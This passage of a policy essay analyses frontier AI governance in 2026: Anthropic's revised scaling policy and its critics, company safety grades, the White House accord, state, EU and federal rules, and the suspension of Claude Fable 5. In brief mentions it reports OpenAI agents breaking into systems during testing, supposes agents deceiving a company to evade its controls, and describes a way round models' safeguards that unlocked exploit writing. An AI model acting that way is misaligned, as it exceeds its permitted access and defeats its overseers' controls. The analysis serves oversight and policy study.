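Other parts of the policy had changed too. In 2024 the company found that its latest tests had run three days late, and it extended the interval between full tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to hurried work. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching it. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. The argument is reasonable, but the timing invites the suspicion that the company could not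 meet the old standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. ASL-3 stays in the first group. Protecting model weights against state-backed thieves is now in the second, so Anthropic recommends it to the industry without promising to do it. This increases the risk from malicious actors because states are the thieves best able to use stolen weights.

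In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the risks from the company's models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The report also covers unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks than those already assessed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company hopes to reach but does not promise to meet.

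Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated research, in two cases. If it clearly leads, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several developers are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which, judging by this market, is the most likely case. Anthropic also concedes it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

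Four revisions followed between April and July 2026, and none restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, which it could already do. The thresholds also changed again. In version 3.0, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it gave significant help to an expert-backed team planning damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists who could lead such a project. The change therefore loosened the policy on assistance but tightened it on damage.

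The threshold for automated research is now more precise, and Anthropic can be heavily automated without reaching it. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly causes progress to run at twice its earlier rate. To meet the second condition, capabilities that used to grow ninefold in a year would have to grow about 81-fold. Version 3.4 states that if AI made Anthropic's research much faster but a chip shortage kept the overall pace unchanged, this would not count, because the company is looking for the start of runaway acceleration. It also cut the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

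### The argument over the pause commitment

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective-action problem: the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued with weak precautions, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

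This argument's commercial claim is consistent with the two-firm game, where a firm that tests alone earns less than if both firms rush. The claim about danger needs more support, because a firm that tests alone in that game still cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, and one company's restraint also lowers the risk in Gan's model. Anthropic can conclude that its pause could make the world less safe only by assuming that its contributions at the frontier would outweigh the danger it would remove by stopping. That may be true, but every developer could believe the same about itself.

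According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also defends it on the grounds that high security standards took great effort to meet and the highest are not yet possible. Anthropic makes the same point about security against the most capable states, quoting the research institute RAND. Another argument for the rewrite is that when crossing a threshold triggers a pause or an enormous bill, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed. The trouble over Opus 4.6 makes this believable, though nobody has shown that the incentive changed Anthropic's answer.

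Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to a moderately favourable view. They compare it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. Dropping the promise openly and publishing more seems better to them than either. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

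They have doubts because the promise, while it stood, made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have sent a signal that governments could not easily ignore. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies the launch will have less effect. They add that Anthropic sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, and that it could have promised things that demanded little of it, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They also argue that if only regulation can solve a collective-action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

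The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is much angrier, although he too prefers an open retreat to a silent one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the company broke promises people had relied on when deciding whether to work for it or support it. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and scolding the doubter for not having read them. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The text always allowed Anthropic to revise it, so whether this was a broken promise depends partly on whether one judges by the text or by what staff said about it. Mowshowitz's complaint is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading and did little to correct it.

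He and Habryka argue that if a company can withdraw a promise without consequences once it becomes inconvenient, nobody should give it credit for the next one. They do not conclude that Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky replied, in effect, that binding promises are a mistake when a company knows too little to choose them well, and that some of Anthropic's earlier ones were bad choices. This is a good reason for developers to promise less, and also a reason for outsiders to rely less on anything a developer promises about models it has not yet built.

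Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit his view was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost to itself. The six-week delay to its next model, announced in November 2026, is the closest it has come so far. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as willing to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so the delay cannot show what Anthropic would do if investors objected.

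The 2023 promise stood for 29 months and never forced a pause. The delay came nine months after Anthropic had dropped that promise, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary rather than required by the policy. The managers' beliefs at the time seem to have mattered more than their earlier written commitment, so the delay is some evidence of good intentions but no evidence that commitments work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also makes a broader pledge that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The pledge includes no threshold or test, so nobody outside the company could tell when it required Anthropic to stop.

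Anthropic's record on its non-binding goals is better. By April 2026 it had met two of them, including one to launch research projects on unusually strong security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a harder goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. The company chose goals it thought achievable and judged the results itself. Still, the filter goal was a research problem that it had declared only moderate confidence in solving, and publishing the target may well have helped the company meet it.

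### What rivals copied

Anthropic hoped that its framework would start what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

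There is decent evidence that safety frameworks spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's, some companies copied Anthropic's weapons filters, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later made such frameworks compulsory for some developers. But filters and documents are a much smaller burden than pausing development, and where commitments were more demanding, companies copied the clauses that let them out.

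OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was vaguer. It recommended some measures to the industry as a whole, because they would do society little good unless everyone took them, and said that the company's own adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

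OpenAI's clause is the easiest for an outsider to check because it requires a rival's release and a public statement, neither of which Google DeepMind's needed. Anthropic's current policy differs from OpenAI's in its starting point. OpenAI starts from strict safeguards and has to find a careless rival before it can relax them. Anthropic starts from modest safeguards and must do more only if it finds that its rivals are careful or that it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund observe the same difference between Anthropic's earlier policies and its current one. Developers seldom know much about one another's precautions, so in practice a company will usually keep the safeguards it started with.

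Clauses of this sort may deter racing rather than just excuse it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a slow pace because each will speed up if the other does. But that threat works only while both firms are going slowly. If firms are already racing, a clause that excuses each of them for as long as any other is careless gives none of them a reason to stop first.

### Two attempts to grade the companies

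The broadest comparison of the companies' practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

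| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. They also complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. They wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisers, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the executives' consent.

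These findings rest largely on public documents, so the institute's politics have little effect on them. Its politics could affect the grades more, because the panel was small and included the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute does not release individual marks, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. Two of the indicators are whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence and whether it took part in the institute's own survey, but a careful company could reasonably decline both. Small differences in score also mean little. OpenAI has dropped from C+ to C since the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the boundary. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for frameworks they have not published, which the index explains by the rules Chinese companies work under. The ranking of the top four above the rest is probably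 sound, but the order within each group is less reliable.

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues took a narrower approach in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checking whether companies had done what they said they would. The White House had obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, on subjects such as outside testing and the labelling of AI-generated content, and 16 companies had signed by 2024. The researchers scored companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, giving credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

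Companies did worst on the promise to protect their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study measured disclosure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak security. A company with excellent security that discloses nothing about it gets the same zero as one with no security, and firms have a legitimate reason not to describe their defences in detail. A high total doesn't guarantee security either. OpenAI came top, and the following summer its own agents got into its systems. The study does establish that, for most signatories, outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise on weights, the commitment that matters most for keeping models from malicious actors. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should have to disclose how they meet a commitment, in a form that others can verify.

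### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, President Trump and six executives signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese developer took part, though Moonshot is close behind the leading American developers.

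The accord asks companies that train and sell frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
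3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already check their financial accounts in much this way. At OpenAI, before the July break-in, a separate internal team or a board committee in direct contact with staff might have stopped the test or acted on the warning that executives set aside.

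But the accord contains no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that laws will eventually follow, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

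Even with full compliance, none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and Gan finds that the accord does not change the incentive to move fast. Audits could still help indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain themselves only when each can see what the other is doing. An auditor trusted by all six signatories might supply some of that knowledge, provided that its findings reached the rivals. Anthropic has gone a little further than the accord by admitting outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. These evaluators can see more than an auditor who reads reports, but they too can stay only as long as the company lets them.

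### Who can remove whom

Whoever controls a company can change its promises, and investors could replace managers who gave up too much profit for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to prevent this. Each is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose written into its charter. This duty gives directors a legal defence for being cautious, but it does little to restrain reckless directors. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not members of the public whom the company endangers.

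Anthropic's filing of October 2026 describes two further protections, which Fortune summarised that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other question, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. The arrangement ends only if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

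The trustees can therefore change most of the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Public shareholders can do neither, so if they had objected to the six-week delay, they could have sold their shares but not reversed it. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the trustees' independence depends on who has to agree to an amendment.

The trustees have limited say over particular models. Under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. The trust receives briefings, approves the choice of outside reviewers and can demand a review. It has a veto only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already just as dangerous, in which case both the board and the trust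 must approve the report. The veto is sensible here because a company in a race will find this argument the most tempting. The policy itself is less well protected. The board must consult the trust before approving changes to it but does not need the trust's consent, and the pause commitment was removed under that procedure.

No crisis has publicly tested the trust, and Mowshowitz sees little reason to count on it, given its membership and the company's past conduct. The founders' vote is easier to judge, because founder control is common and favours whatever the founders want. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, yet the institute's reviewers have graded the company no higher than D+. No voting arrangement can protect Anthropic from its bills either, since it will have to pay its compute suppliers even if the founders prefer to go more slowly.

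OpenAI's structure failed when it was tested in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal power to do this and no duty to investors. But nearly all the employees, many of whom owned stakes in the business, threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest backer. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode shows that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff can leave and an investor is ready to hire them. It does not prove that a board could never stop the release of a model, because the dispute was not over a particular release.

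When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation controls the corporation through a separate right to appoint all of its directors and replace them at any time. The foundation's safety committee can also require precautions, up to halting a release. On paper, this is a stronger power over a single model than any that Anthropic's trustees have. At the time of the change, however, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so replacing the corporation's directors would mostly have required the foundation's directors to remove themselves.

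The events of 2026 provide little evidence about whether the committee works. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders still wanted to know how it had reached the decision. The employees' warning before the July break-in went to executives. If warnings stop at that level, a committee that can halt a release cannot act on them.

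## Binding rules, audits and agreements among developers

Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment because it had made the commitment to itself. A company cannot release itself from a legal duty, and a law can also bind all of the company's competitors. In the two-firm game, a fine of more than 20 for rushing would make both firms test, but only if someone could detect rushing and collect the fine.

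So far, American law mostly requires developers to publish what they do about danger and lets them set the pace of development. The European Union (EU) requires developers to do some of the safety work and can impose much larger fines.

### Disclosure and incident reports

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first American law written for frontier models. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later adjustments to the model. The heavier duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

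These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover danger thresholds, precautions, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights. By the time it launches a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation.

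The law therefore makes a company's promise enforceable only while it remains in the company's framework. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law permits changes like Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a modest framework is easier to comply with than an ambitious one.

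Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. But a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury, although a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

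New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too requires large developers to publish a framework and adhere to it (Davis Polk, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments followed in March. They cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adopted California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The state's Department of Financial Services received broad powers to make and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Those powers could matter more than the fines, because the department can add detail to the requirements without a new act.

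Fines of this size are unlikely to change a large developer's plans. Anthropic has annualized revenue of $65 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A public lawsuit by a state would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

The EU's AI Act allows larger fines. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, wherever they are based. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must document how they built and tested the model. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's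 AI Office supervises compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models itself, require providers to withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (almost $2 billion for Anthropic) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They also use outside evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The act still binds Meta, which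 must show that it complies in some other way.

Disclosure could also slow the race if it let rivals see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers hold back only if they can see this. The American laws do little to make progress visible, because developers publish their reports at launch and send their summaries of internal risk to the state in confidence. Rivals therefore learn nothing from these documents about a model that a company is using in secret.

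### Employees who report a danger

Employees usually know about a danger before regulators do. California's law forbids frontier developers to punish or silence certain employees who report one. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The survey by Saeri and colleagues uses a far higher threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion.

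Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, tell whoever made a report each month what the company has done about it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The OpenAI employees could have used such a channel to give their warning without going through the executives, but a quarterly report would be too slow to stop a test already under way.

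The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. The new law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside researchers. This exclusion could matter to the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, since their dispute with the company partly concerns work with outside researchers.

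### Outside audits

The California and New York laws leave developers to describe their own compliance. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it disappeared during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Illinois then became the first state to require independent audits. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits start in January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

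The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. They would catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but a developer that promised very little could pass easily. Financial audits avoid this problem because companies do not write their own accounting standards.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would have to follow a framework that met federal minimum requirements and have their compliance audited every year. The largest would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found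 an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has the heaviest duties | Outside check | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
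| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act | In force | Models over 10²⁵ operations | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US, FRONTIER Act | Bill | Over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Yearly audit and licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

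The verifier's standard is the weakest part of the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition at least counts harm to outsiders, but nobody can measure either the benefits or the risk with much confidence, and a verifier that assumed a large enough benefit could approve almost anything. Even Anthropic's own staff found the results of its tests for biological danger ambiguous. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules, whose evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist.

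Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers. To offset this, the bill would require verifiers to prove their independence from the industry, and a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it, which gives it a strong reason to report problems. Even so, probably fewer than ten companies would need verifiers, so a verifier that offended one of them could lose a large part of its business.

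### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers to check much of their own work. It certifies new aircraft but has too few engineers to examine every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and decided to update its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing changed it so that it also worked at low speeds and could move the tail surface about four times as far, based on readings from a single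 sensor.

The FAA had delegated most of the certification work, eventually including the safety assessment of the system that included MCAS. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the officials responsible for pilot training to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and they agreed without knowing about the 2016 change. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive new training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed time in a simulator.

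The House Transportation Committee's investigation, published in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

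A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused the MCAS flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. Missing information explains much of the failure, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying despite this estimate while Boeing worked on the software.

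Since Congress changed the law in December 2020, manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including changes to systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf and can penalise managers who pressure those employees. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical feature. Separately, the FAA took back the final inspection of every new 737 MAX and returned part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

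Frontier developers have even more control over their own approval than Boeing had, because no agency in the United States has to approve a model. The FRONTIER Act would avoid one fault in Boeing's approval process by using verifiers who do not work for the developer. Late changes like the one Boeing made to MCAS would be harder to guard against, because developers often adjust a model between the first tests and the launch, and a verifier that has examined an early version may not know what to ask about the final one.

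### Testing and permission before release

Under a licensing rule, a developer would need government approval before releasing a model. In the two-firm game, such a rule would make both firms test and earn 50 each, because neither could reach customers first by rushing. It would also delay useful products. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can reasonably object that the delay would harm patients and businesses for little benefit.

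President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary government review of AI models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order directs agencies to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and developers that decline to take part face no penalty.

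Ropes & Gray (2026) note that the National Security Agency will run the tests and that the order sets up extensive procedures for a voluntary scheme. A later government could make the same process compulsory, though it would probably need Congress's approval to require a general licence. The politics are delicate. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that less than two weeks before signing, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead.

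Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed something much closer to a licence. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. Those that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in eight minutes, so the power to stop a sale would matter much more than the fine.

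Requiring permission to release a model also comes too late for some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a thief can steal weights as soon as training ends. To address these dangers, a licence would also have to cover training and internal use, which would mean putting inspectors inside the companies.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the voluntary order, the government took two models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way round the models' safeguards, which let users access the models' full ability to find unknown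 software flaws and write programs to exploit them.

The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters are fairly common for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never before used one to cut off all foreigners from a product that previously needed no licence.

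The department relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence where goods might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions, it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

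On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. He ended the controls altogether on 30 June, after 18 days. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards by then. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

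The United States can stop a frontier model within hours, though perhaps not lawfully. If the flaw was as serious as the government believed, the letter's main advantage was speed. But the government did not publish the order or its reasons, so other developers could not tell which flaws would bring a similar order. Just Security also mentions speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had named the company a supply-chain risk in February. Publishing the reasons would have made that suspicion easier to test. In *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute.

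The FRONTIER Act contains such a process. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A hearing would also help protect a developer if a competitor exaggerated a flaw to get the developer's model suspended. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Fable 5 might not have been restricted under the bill, since the government would have had to show a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

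### Congress and the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors name the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. States could still apply general laws, so an ordinary negligence claim against a developer should survive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years. LawAI, a legal research institute, called that draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without stronger federal powers and a narrower override.

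A single national rule has advantages. Companies would not have to learn three reporting deadlines, and federal officials have access to secret intelligence that a state office lacks. The danger is that Congress removes the state laws and puts little in their place, or that a later administration declines to enforce the federal law. To guard against lax federal enforcement, the bill lets state attorneys general enforce many of its duties.

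The president has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the government has to persuade a court. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law that addresses algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

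Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

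### Limits on capability or speed

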